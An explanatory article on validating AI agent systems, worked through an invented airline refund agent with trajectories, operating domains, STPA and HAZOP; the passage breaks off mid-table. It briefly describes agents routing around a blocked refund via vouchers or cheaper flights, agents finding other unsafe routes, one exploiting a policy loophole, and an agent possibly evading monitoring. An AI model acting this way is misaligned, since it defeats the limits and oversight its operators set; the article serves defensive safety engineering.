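# Validating AI agent systems: how it differs from software testing and machine-learning model validation

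## Agents, tests and validation: the basic ideas

An AI agent system consists of a language model, the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it act, and the people who supervise it. It pursues a goal over several steps. It looks something up, reads the result, decides what to do next, and often changes something outside the conversation, such as a file or a customer's account. Validating an agent system means gathering evidence that the whole system behaves acceptably in the conditions where people will use it.

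Validating an agent system resembles two older practices, software testing and model validation. Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with its specification. Model validators check that a statistical or machine-learning model uses sound methods and is accurate enough for its intended use, measuring accuracy mainly on data not used in training. An agent system contains both a program and a model, so it needs both kinds of check. Most of the difficulty comes from long chains of actions in which the model chooses each step, which neither practice was developed to handle.

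### One request at an invented airline

This example uses an invented airline and invented numbers. The airline's customer-service agent handles 10,000 requests a month. The agent can change bookings, and it can refund up to $500 without human approval. The airline tolerates at most one unauthorised refund per 10,000 requests, or one a month.

A customer writes that she needs to fly on Saturday instead of Friday. Her message goes first to the harness, the conventional software around the model. The harness combines the airline's instructions, its fare rules, a description of each tool and her message into one long text. The model reads this text and produces more text. It cannot access or change a booking directly, so it writes a request, in a format the harness recognises, to look up her booking and the Saturday flights. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls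 the model again.

The model has found a Saturday seat that costs $120 less and asks the customer whether she wants it. When she says yes, the model requests the change, and the harness passes the request to the reservation system, which changes the booking record from Friday to Saturday. The model then requests a $120 refund. The harness checks that the amount is within the $500 limit and issues the refund, and the model writes a confirmation.

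In this design the $500 limit sits in ordinary code, and a tester can check it like any other code. The judgement that the airline owes this customer $120 comes from the model. The confirmation needs a separate check, because a message saying that a change was made doesn't show that it was. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same case. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. If a developer replaces either one, the old results are for a different system.

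### The trajectory

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of research on agent validation, write it as a finite sequence:

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), (s₁, a₁, m₁), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

Here s_t is the state at step t, which covers the agent's memory and the documents it has retrieved as well as the relevant facts outside it, such as the booking record. The action a_t is whatever the agent does in that state: calling a tool, writing a message, handing over to a person, stopping. The annotation m_t holds the notes that a reviewer would need later, such as the name of the tool, the time and the version of a document. The invented request looks like this:

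| t | State | Action | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Message has arrived; record shows Friday | Look up booking and Saturday flights | Tool name, time |
| 1 | Booking, seats and fare rules are in the model's text | Offer the Saturday seat and a $120 refund | Time, version of the fare rules |
| 2 | Customer has agreed | Change the booking | Tool name, time |
| 3 | Record shows Saturday | Refund $120 | Tool name, amount, result of the $500 check |
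| 4 | Payment system shows the refund | Send the confirmation | Time |
| 5 | Customer has the confirmation | Stop | Time |

The last step is T = 5, so the trajectory has six entries. It ends with an action and leaves out the result of that action. Little is lost here because the last action is stopping, and s₅ already includes the new booking and the refund. The definition also allows for states that nobody sees in full. If the customer meant Saturday of next week, that fact is part of the state even though neither the agent nor its testers know it.

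A second run could end with the same Saturday booking and the same $120, even though the agent changed the booking before asking the customer. A check of the final record would pass both runs, although the airline would not want the agent to do this again. This is why Mirto and colleagues treat the trajectory as what needs validating. They argue that a test suite can exercise every tool call separately and still miss calls made in the wrong order, an unsafe state in the middle of a run, or a faulty recovery from an error.

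### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the system is what its use requires. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW, gave the distinction its best-known wording: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation (quoted in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation*, 2010).

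The slides also give the formal definitions from Boehm's 1984 article, which are narrower than the slogan. Verification there means checking that the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the phase before. Validation means evaluating the finished software against the software requirements, without checking whether those requirements were any good. For its AI risk framework, NIST, the US standards agency, takes a later definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, in which validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application".

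The invented airline's agent could meet its specification, which is the first question, and still be unfit for its use, which is the second. Suppose the specification lets anyone change a booking who gives the booking reference and the passenger's surname. The agent always asks for both and refuses when either is wrong, and testers can easily verify this. But both items appear on boarding passes, and people post photographs of boarding passes online, so strangers can change other people's flights. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that software engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program have not met their full responsibility.

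### Three kinds of checking side by side

In software testing, unit tests check one function, integration tests check several parts together, and regression tests repeat old checks after a change. Each needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether a result is correct. The simplest oracle is an expected value that a programmer writes into the test.

Model validation developed largely in banks and other organizations that use statistical models to make expensive decisions. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) lists its four usual parts: conceptual soundness (whether the method and its assumptions suit the purpose), implementation testing, outcome analysis (comparing predictions with what happened), and ongoing monitoring. People other than the model's developers do this work, and internal auditors check them. The practice does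 not automatically extend to agents. American Banker reported that US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of scope when they revised their model validation guidance in April 2026.

Agent validation borrows from software testing and machine-learning model validation, and it examines the whole system. Its results often go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system holds under stated conditions.

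| | Software testing | Model validation | Agent validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object checked | A program or one of its parts | A trained model on its own | Model, harness, tools, memory, permissions and supervisors together |
| Typical evidence | Results of unit, integration and regression tests | Review of the method; error rates on unseen data; predictions against later events | Many trajectories in realistic surroundings, with their final states; records from operation |
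| Main assumption | The same input gives an equivalent result, and the specification settles which result is right | Future cases resemble the validation data | The tested situations resemble the operating conditions, and someone can judge a whole run |
| What a pass means | The program met its specification on the inputs tried | The model is accurate enough for one stated use, on similar cases | This version behaved acceptably, at a measured rate, in the stated conditions |

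For the invented airline, the first column covers the code that enforces the $500 limit, and the second covers how often the model reads a fare rule correctly. The airline cares about how many unauthorised refunds to expect in 10,000 requests, and neither column gives that figure.

### Five mismatches

Mirto and colleagues group the problems that agents cause for classical testing into five mismatches. The list is a good guide to what goes wrong, but it is their own synthesis and was not derived from data. They also acknowledge that it compares agents with a simplified picture of testing, which experienced testers would qualify.

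The determinacy mismatch arises because testers expect a classical test to give the same result, or a predictably equivalent one, each time it runs. A language model usually draws each next piece of text at random from a set of likely ones, so the invented agent may handle the same request in several ways. In one run it reads the fare rules and then writes to the customer. In another it asks her a question before reading the rules, which is just as good. In a third it never opens the rules and gets the refund right by luck. A test that requires the first run's sequence of tool calls would wrongly fail the second run, and a test that checks only the refund would wrongly pass the third. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers, advises against requiring rigid sequences on complex tasks because the model may take an unexpected path that is entirely correct. It also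 advises against blocking a code change because of a single run, since the results are noisy. Testers therefore have to describe which variation is acceptable, which is harder than writing down one right answer.

Decomposition means drawing conclusions about a whole system from its parts. Suppose that the airline's refund tool pays a customer $300, but its reply arrives late. The harness reports a timeout, as designed, and the model reasonably tries again, which pays the customer another $300. Each payment is below the $500 limit for approval, so the airline has paid $600 without anyone approving it, even though every part passed its own tests. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people build such systems, recounts a real case with the same structure. Users of Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others,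 complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Its engineers could not tell whether the search queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault. They found the causes only after they added tracing, a step-by-step record of what the system did in production.

Requirements for agents are also hard to specify. Classical testing works best when engineers can state a requirement as a relation between inputs and outputs, and nobody can do that for "escalate appropriately" or "use tools safely", two examples from Mirto and colleagues. Even a requirement that looks precise can go wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written, but in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the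 customer. Whether that counts as a success depends on whom the agent works for. An airline would call it a failure if it had written the policy to prevent this, but might be grateful if it had forgotten the case. Someone has to decide which outcome is right before a test can check for it.

The environment is whatever surrounds the system during a test. Classical tests run against fixtures and mocks, which are stable stand-ins for databases and outside services. In the hypothetical airline's test setup, a seat is always available on Saturday and the simulated customers tell the truth. On the day of a storm, hundreds of customers write at once, a seat disappears between the search and the booking, and one man insists that someone on the phone promised him a full refund. Mirto and colleagues call for simulation, deliberately hostile scenarios, and monitoring once the system is in use.

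The temporal mismatch is the easiest of the five to overlook, because nothing visibly breaks. Suppose the invented agent passes all its tests in March. By June the supplier has updated the model, somebody has rewritten the fare rules, and the agent's stored notes contain forty remarks about fees waived during a week of strikes, so it now treats waivers as normal practice. The harness is unchanged and no release test has failed, but the March results no longer describe the system in use. Mirto and colleagues call this evidence decay and trace it to drift in memory or retrieved documents, changes in tools, and changes in the surroundings or the workload. An update can even arrive in the middle of a run. Ge and colleagues report that Claude Research runs for long enough that this could happen, so its engineers kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually.

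### How new are these problems?

The difficulties of testing agents are less new than a list of five mismatches suggests. Software that does several things at once has always been hard to test. When two booking terminals try to sell the last seat at the same moment, the result depends on which message arrives first, so the same test can pass one day and fail the next. Mirto and colleagues concede that testing research has long dealt with such nondeterminism in concurrent and distributed software. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026), a paper on validating agents, cites 1982 work by Weyuker for this difficulty. Mirto and colleagues make a similar concession about control systems, such as the software that steers a vehicle or runs a plant, where engineers already test a controller together with the process it controls, inject faults, and watch for stale data and bad timing.

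Vague requirements are an even older problem. For his 1979 paper, Boehm drew on fifty term papers about recent software projects in the Los Angeles area. One student complained of a specification full of untestable requirements, in which phrases like "appropriate response" were common. Boehm also cited a 1961 article in which W. A. Hosier warned against requirements that nobody could ever show a program to meet, such as that it should "satisfactorily process all input traffic". "Escalate appropriately" is vague in the same way. Boehm's engineers could fix a vague requirement by writing a better one, but an airline that could list in advance every situation that calls for a human could program the list, and would have less need of a language model to recognise those situations.

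What remains, according to Mirto and colleagues, are three properties that are specific to agents or that agents make worse.

The first is an open-ended set of actions, which the model chooses as it goes, partly by chance. A concurrent program can run its steps in a huge number of orders, but the steps are all in the code. The invented agent, by contrast, can write any sentence to a customer, including a promise that the airline will waive her fee, without calling a tool. Nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories, so every test oracle covers only some of them.

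The second is the use of natural-language interfaces. The model learns what a tool does from a written description, which works as a contract that nobody has formally specified. At the invented airline, a colleague might change the refund tool's description from "refunds the fare" to "refunds the fare and any fees where suitable". The code and the input and output types stay the same, and every conventional interface test still passes, but the agent starts refunding fees.

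The third property is memory that changes. An agent that keeps notes behaves according to its history, so two copies of the same version can come to behave differently within one deployment. This property may matter more in future than it has in research so far. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues examined, only 40 dealt with systems that have persistent memory, while 150 dealt with systems that have memory for a single session.

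They tie the determinacy and specification mismatches mainly to the first two properties, and the temporal mismatch to the third. They regard the environment mismatch as largely shared with control engineering. They don't tie the decomposition mismatch to any of the three properties. That seems fair, since failures between parts that each work correctly are common in distributed software, though interfaces written in prose create more places for such failures to start.

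The older methods therefore remain useful, within limits. Component tests still suit the parts whose outputs are stable, and interface tests the boundaries between programs. Version control now has to cover the model and the tool descriptions as well as the code. Mirto and colleagues argue that none of these methods justifies moving from sound components to a claim about whole trajectories.

### What the research covers

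The same study offers a rough measure of where researchers have put their effort. It is a mapping study, which classifies and counts publications. Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for papers that first appeared between January 2019 and March 2026. They had 4,767 distinct records and 49 further candidates from citations and informal sources, and they kept 262 papers. Each received one main subject:

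| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: does the agent do its task well? | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety, including security against attack | 61 | 23.3% |
| Several agents working together | 47 | 17.9% |
| Regulation and auditable evidence | 35 | 13.4% |
| Validity over time | 14 | 5.3% |

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contribute a benchmark or another scored evaluation. The field is young, with 209 of the 262 papers dating from 2025 or the first quarter of 2026.

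These numbers measure only volume, because Mirto and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality. The 14 papers on time could be excellent and many of the 105 on behaviour poor. One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected papers. A second reviewer did label the 262 included papers independently, and chose the same main subject for 226 of them. Some counts also depend heavily on the databases searched. Without the 110 papers that came only from IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, the regulatory group shrinks from 35 papers to 6. But behaviour stays the largest group in every such check, and time stays the smallest or ties for last.

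Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents, sorted them by stage of development, and found a compatible pattern. Controlled evaluations are common, and evidence from sustained operation is scarcer. An airline would find plenty of published methods for scoring its agent before launch, but far fewer for checking whether the score from March still holds in June. Testing received the largest share of the work in their survey and requirements the smallest, even though testers need requirements to compare results against.

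## Stating what the system must do and how it could cause harm

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries write a specification, a statement of intended use, and a hazard analysis, which is a methodical search for ways the system could contribute to harm. An agent system needs all three, and the work starts with deciding what counts as part of the system.

### Where the system ends

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, treats the system's boundary as the analyst's choice and advises including whatever the designers can at least partly control. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant may kill people if the wind carries it to a nearby city, but engineers can control only the release. The release is therefore a hazard, meaning a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough.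 A loss is damage to anything that stakeholders value.

For the invented airline, the boundary includes the model, the harness, the tools, the agent's notes, the fare rules and the employees who approve refunds above $500. Customers and the weather are outside it. The company that supplies the model is harder to place, because the airline cannot control how the supplier trains the model but can usually choose which version to run. That choice belongs inside the boundary.

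A boundary around the software alone would leave out the supervisor with two hundred refunds waiting for approval, though it would make testing easier. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed a coding agent used inside an AI company and drew the boundary around the whole company.

### Operating conditions

Makers of automated vehicles write down an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the vehicle standard SAE J3016, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. For example, ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* describes a motorway system whose domain is a divided four-lane motorway in dry weather.

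A developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain. According to guidance from the University of York, they must also show that it can detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If they can't show this, they may have to narrow the domain.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a stated domain, because the model has too many possible uses. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

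The invented airline could start with this:

| | Inside the conditions | Outside: hand over to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Passengers, and people who booked for them, writing in English | Travel agents, journalists |
| Tasks | Date changes, refunds, questions about fares | Injuries, legal claims |
| Tools and data | Reservation and payment systems running; fare rules checked today | Either system down; older fare rules |
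| Permissions | Refunds of up to $500 per booking | Larger refunds |

Software can check the last two rows, but the first two are harder to check. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that most work on ODDs represents the domain as a space with one dimension per parameter. Rainfall and speed fit this scheme because a monitor can measure them and compare them with a range. The scheme has limits even for driving. Nobody can list every conceivable situation, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tree-like lists of categories are too simple for a complex domain.

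Language has few measurable dimensions. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) mentions a rare exception, a study in which a model had to keep track of a coin from a written description. The domain ended at two flips, so a program could check whether an input was inside it by counting the flips. The same guide gives an easy example of input outside the domain, a cake recipe sent to an assistant that fixes internet connections. It is harder to classify a message from a customer of the invented airline who writes, "My father died on Tuesday and I can't face the Friday flight." This is a date change, but it may also call for a refund under a bereavement rule or a conversation with a human. Deciding requires reading the message, and at 10,000 requests a month the reader will probably be another language model. *Defining Operational Conditions* excludes neural detectors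 because a learned detector would need its own assurance and its own ODD.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) focuses more on what the agent may do than on what people may say to it. Its "operational envelope" has five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy. The levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests, to L3, where it acts alone and reports afterwards. The paper's example agent, which looks for money laundering, may flag transactions and file reports but may not approve loans, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. A run complies if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the subject areas, and satisfies the safety properties and regulatory rules.

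This format is useful. The list of permitted actions is easy to enforce in code, but someone still has to judge whether a subject is in scope. The check also applies to each step separately, so the two $300 refunds from the earlier example would both pass unless the recorded state included a running total.

### Requirements that a run can violate

Mirto and colleagues used "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is too vague to test. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such a goal precise, using a calendar agent that resolves clashes between meetings. The agent is required to promptly notify all other attendees when it changes an event. The paper turns this requirement into a specification that one email to every attendee must directly follow each call to the tool that updates events. Anyone with the record of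 a run can check whether the emails are there. The specification also rules out some good behaviour, since an agent that moved two meetings and then sent one email about both would fail.

*Soteria* (2026) gives the general form. It records a run as a list of tool calls with their arguments and results:

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (a_k, x_k, r_k)⟩

Each tool's contract consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. Specifications are logical formulas about the whole run. A run conforms if it satisfies every specification and every call meets its tool's precondition. Programmers have long written contracts for single functions, but specifications matter more for agents because they can catch the double refund.

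The invented airline might write:

- **R1.** For every booking b and every step t, the total refunded on b up to step t is at most $500, or an employee approved the excess before step t.
- **R2.** The agent hands over to an employee before any further change or payment if the customer asks for a person, reports a death or an injury, or mentions legal action, or if two tool calls in a row fail.
- **R3.** The agent tells a customer that a booking has changed only if the reservation record shows the change.

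R2 replaces "escalate appropriately" with a requirement that a run can violate. It will miss some cases, such as the customer who writes "he won't be needing his ticket now". To cover such cases, the airline could ask experienced staff to mark a few hundred old conversations as needing a person or not, and then require the agent's decisions to match theirs at a stated rate. Model validators use this second kind of requirement.

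The airline can now also define an unauthorised refund as any payment that breaks R1 or the fare rules. Showing that at most one request in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised refund is a separate statistical problem.

Using a language model to translate ordinary language into a formal specification is risky. Dantas (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of research on specifying and enforcing agent behaviour, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. These figures may not hold for other benchmarks or formal languages, but a specification with the wrong meaning can pass every later check, so a person who knows the business has to read each one.

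### FMEA and HAZOP

Requirements written from memory cover the harms that somebody remembered. Hazard analysis makes the search more orderly.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, what the effect would be, and what would prevent or limit it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also describes an extension, FMECA, that ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability. At the invented airline, the refund tool fails by replying late because the payment system is slow, and the effect is a second payment. A unique number for each refund would let the payment system reject the repeat.

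*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method as AI-FMEA. It adds planning and action failures for agents, and each entry includes a signal that would reveal the problem. It also covers human and organisational conditions, such as unclear escalation paths.

Khlaaf thinks FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw causes trouble whenever the conditions for it arise, and only a design change removes it. Trained models are harder still because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Her objection is strong when someone assigns a failure rate to "the model reasons badly" and multiplies it to calculate risk. It is weaker when the FMEA table is used as a list of questions about tools and connections, where late replies and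 changed data formats are familiar problems.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, looks for deviations from what the designers intended. It began in the chemical industry in the early 1970s. A team from different disciplines takes an item, one of its parameters and a guide word, and asks what would happen if the parameter deviated in the way the guide word describes. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow, and "too much". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) lists common guide words such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "other than".

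These words work well on a tool call. With "other than", the invented agent refunds a card other than the one that paid, which is a well-known way to steal money. With "as well as", it refunds the fare and also gives a voucher.

The method depends heavily on the team. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), its results become doubtful when the boundary is vague, analysts have no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the number of combinations grows very quickly if they go into too much detail. HAZOP also takes the intended behaviour as given, so it can miss harm that involves no deviation from it. For example, the airline in the first section intended its agent to identify customers by surname and booking reference, so a stranger with a photograph of a boarding pass could use the agent while it worked as intended.

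### Harm with no broken part

In 1999 the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, as planned. The movement made sensors in the legs send a brief false signal of touchdown, which engineers knew could happen. The software was supposed to stop the descent engines on touchdown, so the false signal made it stop them while the craft was still 40 metres above the ground. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that every component performed as designed. The software's requirements did not mention the false signal, so the software would have passed a test against them.

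Doshi and colleagues describe a milder case. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The calendar agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's colleagues to explain why. The calendar tool returned the right event, and the email tool delivered the message. There was no attacker, and the user approved the change. The harm came from combining a tool that reads private details with one that sends messages to other people.

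System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of the current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. The lander's process model wrongly had the craft on the ground. Much of a language-model agent's process model is in the text its harness provides and any saved notes, so a missing tool result or an outdated note can cause the same kind of error.

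### STPA applied to refunds

The method has four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then asks what could cause those actions. Everything below refers to the invented airline.

The losses are L1, the airline loses money; L2, a customer loses money or a journey; and L3, a customer's private information reaches someone else. The hazards are states of the whole system that somebody can prevent:

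- **H1.** The airline has paid a refund that its rules do not allow. [L1]
- **H2.** A customer has not received money that the airline owes. [L2]
- **H3.** A booking differs from what the customer agreed to. [L1, L2]
- **H4.** Someone without a right to a booking can see or change it. [L2, L3]

None of these hazards mentions the model or a tool. Leveson and Thomas insist on leaving causes out, because naming one so early makes analysts overlook others. They also advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a first constraint, so H1 becomes "the airline must pay only refunds that its rules allow". A second constraint, in case prevention fails, is that the airline must detect a wrong refund and stop further ones.

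The control structure shows who directs whom:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set fare rules and refund limits | Monthly totals, complaints |
| Refund supervisors | Approve or refuse large refunds; pause the agent | Agent's requests and summaries |
| Agent (model and harness) | Issue refund, change booking, send message, hand over, save note | Tool results, customer's messages |

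The supervisors see requests for large refunds through the agent's own summaries, so if the agent has misunderstood a case, they may well approve a refund based on that misunderstanding.

The third step takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas gives four ways: the controller does not provide an action that safety requires, provides an unsafe one, provides it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out a standard form for the answer, with a source, a type, the control action, its context and a link to a hazard. For "issue refund":

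| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Agent does not refund the $120 difference after moving a customer to a cheaper flight [H2] | Every such change ends with the refund or a handover | Simulate customers who never ask for the money; compare payments with the fare rules |
| Provided | Agent issues a refund when the payment system has already paid it but not yet replied [H1] | No repeat until the payment record shows that the first attempt failed | Pay the refund, hold back the reply, add up the payments |
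| Too early or too late | Agent refunds $120 before the reservation system confirms the Saturday seat [H1, H3] | Refunds for a change follow a confirmed change | Sell the last seat between the search and the booking |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Agent pays two of four passengers in a family and closes the conversation [H2] | The case stays open until payments match the amount owed | Make the tool fail after the second payment |

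The last type suits continuous actions such as braking. A single refund happens all at once, so the family booking is an imperfect example of this type.

The fourth step is to look for causes, and one unsafe action can have several. The agent might repeat a refund because the payment system's reply is late, or because the customer says, truthfully or not, that the money never came. A unique refund number prevents the first kind of repeat. In the second case, the agent may open a new request with a new number, so the harness has to check the payment record.

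All this takes work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At that ratio, the agent's five control actions would produce 20 unsafe control actions and 80 loss scenarios, not counting any for the supervisors.

### What published analyses found

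Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, state that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They wrote this in 2018, so the claim does not cover language-model agents. A few recent analyses do cover these agents.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They assumed that logging, restricted permissions and human review were in place. Their STPA modelled three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. One finding was that the oversight team could order the agent to stop too late, because the approval procedure took too long or the warning sat in a queue.

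One analysis combined STPA with two related methods, which identified problems that testing the model would not reveal. The first method checks planning documents for gaps. It showed that companies' published safety frameworks named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The second examines how ordinary variation builds up. It pointed to human reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code, and so tend to confirm what the agent says it did.

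But the study is based on public documents, and nobody has checked whether these things happen in practice. Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect other analysts to produce different lists.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. Checking each controller's actions against the four types of unsafe control action revealed an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) split the four types into six and found language models effective at working through the checklist.

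Analysts can check such a list for completeness by filling the grid, with an entry for every combination of control action and type. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) aims to give scenarios a similar formal structure so that reviewers can find gaps. A full grid shows that the analysts considered every combination in it, but it can't reveal a controller that they left out.

Doshi and colleagues went further for their calendar agent. They described the tools and rules in Alloy, a formal modelling language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still do useful tasks such as moving a meeting and telling the participants. This is strong evidence about the formal model, but in the real calendar the protection depends on somebody having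 labelled the appointment as private.

Tuan and Sanyal measured coverage against an outside list, which is less common. They generated test scenarios from structured descriptions of industry rules and compared them with 125 requirements taken from regulations. Scenarios built around invented customer types covered 33.1% of the requirements. Those built from industry rules covered 48.3%, so even the better method missed about half of the requirements already written in regulations.

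### Routes that nobody listed

An autopilot has a fixed set of commands, so an analyst can work through them all. The hypothetical agent's "send message" command is only one row in the control structure, but the agent could use it to make any promise that can be written, so an analyst cannot work through every case.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents on simulated airline and retail tasks with explicit rules, using two fairly small open models. According to Dantas's summary, even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Stronger models might find more permitted routes, but they might also find more forbidden ones.

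Suppose the harness at the invented airline blocks a $700 refund. The agent, still trying to satisfy the customer, issues a $500 refund and a $200 voucher, or moves her to a cheaper flight and refunds the difference. The rule "the agent must not issue refunds above $500" covers neither case. It is safer to constrain the result by requiring that the total value a customer receives without approval, in cash, vouchers, waived fees and written promises, not exceed $500. Giving the agent fewer tools also helps. Doshi and colleagues deliberately study agents with one narrow task because they think it is hard to say precisely what safe behaviour would be for a general-purpose agent.

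Carlucci and colleagues note that their method for studying ordinary variation assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. That assumption would fail if an agent adapted its behaviour to avoid being monitored. Analysts would then have to treat the agent as they treat an attacker, and ask what it could do with its permissions regardless of its instructions.

### Who can judge the requirements

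In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) argue that it is up to the end users and the "principal stakeholders" (the people the system is mainly meant to benefit) to decide whether the requirements are right. They regard agentic AI as a way of delivering software to a business, and they doubt that a model's general performance, however good, can validate one company's application.

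They give three reasons, all about missing information. The model's training data did not include the company's private circumstances. The application's developers know too little about what stakeholders need and about the model, which its supplier may change. Stakeholders need confidence in their own use of the system, which a supplier's general guarantees cannot provide. Errors also accumulate over several steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), if the errors are independent and it never corrects one.

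In their design process, the designer first describes the stakeholders and their incentives, and then the objectives. The next step resembles hazard analysis. The designer assumes that the agent achieves every objective perfectly, and looks for perverse results. If the invented airline asked its agent to close conversations quickly, the agent might learn that a $50 refund ends most arguments, and customers might start arguing to get refunds. HAZOP would miss this because the agent is doing what its designers intended. The designer then builds the system and asks the stakeholders whether it works.

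Benthall and Clark add that good validation may make the large model unnecessary, because a simpler program can meet a well-defined goal. That seems right for R1, which is arithmetic. It is less convincing for the message about the dead father, where the airline's best requirement was a set of examples marked by its staff. The paper makes its argument without reporting any experiments.

Its main point is sound. Only the airline can say whether a loophole in its fare rules is a mistake or deliberate leniency, and only customers can say whether a confirmation made sense to them. But neither group will see many of the rare failures. At the tolerated rate of one unauthorised refund in 10,000 conversations, a manager who reads 200 a month can expect to see one such refund about every four years. Some failures are also invisible to the people affected. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran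 an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and a missed match gives the same result as a customer who is not on the list.

Principals can also want the wrong thing. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intend, since safety engineers also have to ask whom the intended behaviour could hurt. The invented airline saves money whenever its agent fails to mention a refund. A customer who never learns that the airline owes her $120 will not complain, so someone who is not responsible for the refund budget should check for H2.

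## Testing the conventional software around the model

Much of an agent system is ordinary software, which engineers can test before they run the model. In the invented airline's agent, ordinary code adds up earlier refunds, blocks payments above $500, reads the model's requests and handles a slow payment system. Tests of this code take seconds and normally give the same result every time. They can't show that the agent refunds the right people, but they can catch faults that would otherwise turn up in expensive runs of the whole system, where it is much harder to tell which part failed.

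### What ordinary tests can settle

Ordinary tests work well wherever the code has one right answer. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, list such tests for each part of an agent, drawing on work at BMW and Amazon Web Services. One writes data to the agent's memory and reads it back, and another tries to read a different user's memory. The invented airline could start with these:

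| Part of the harness | Test |
|---|---|
| Tool wrapper, which turns the model's request into a call to another program | A refund of $120 reaches the payment system as $120 and not as 120 cents |
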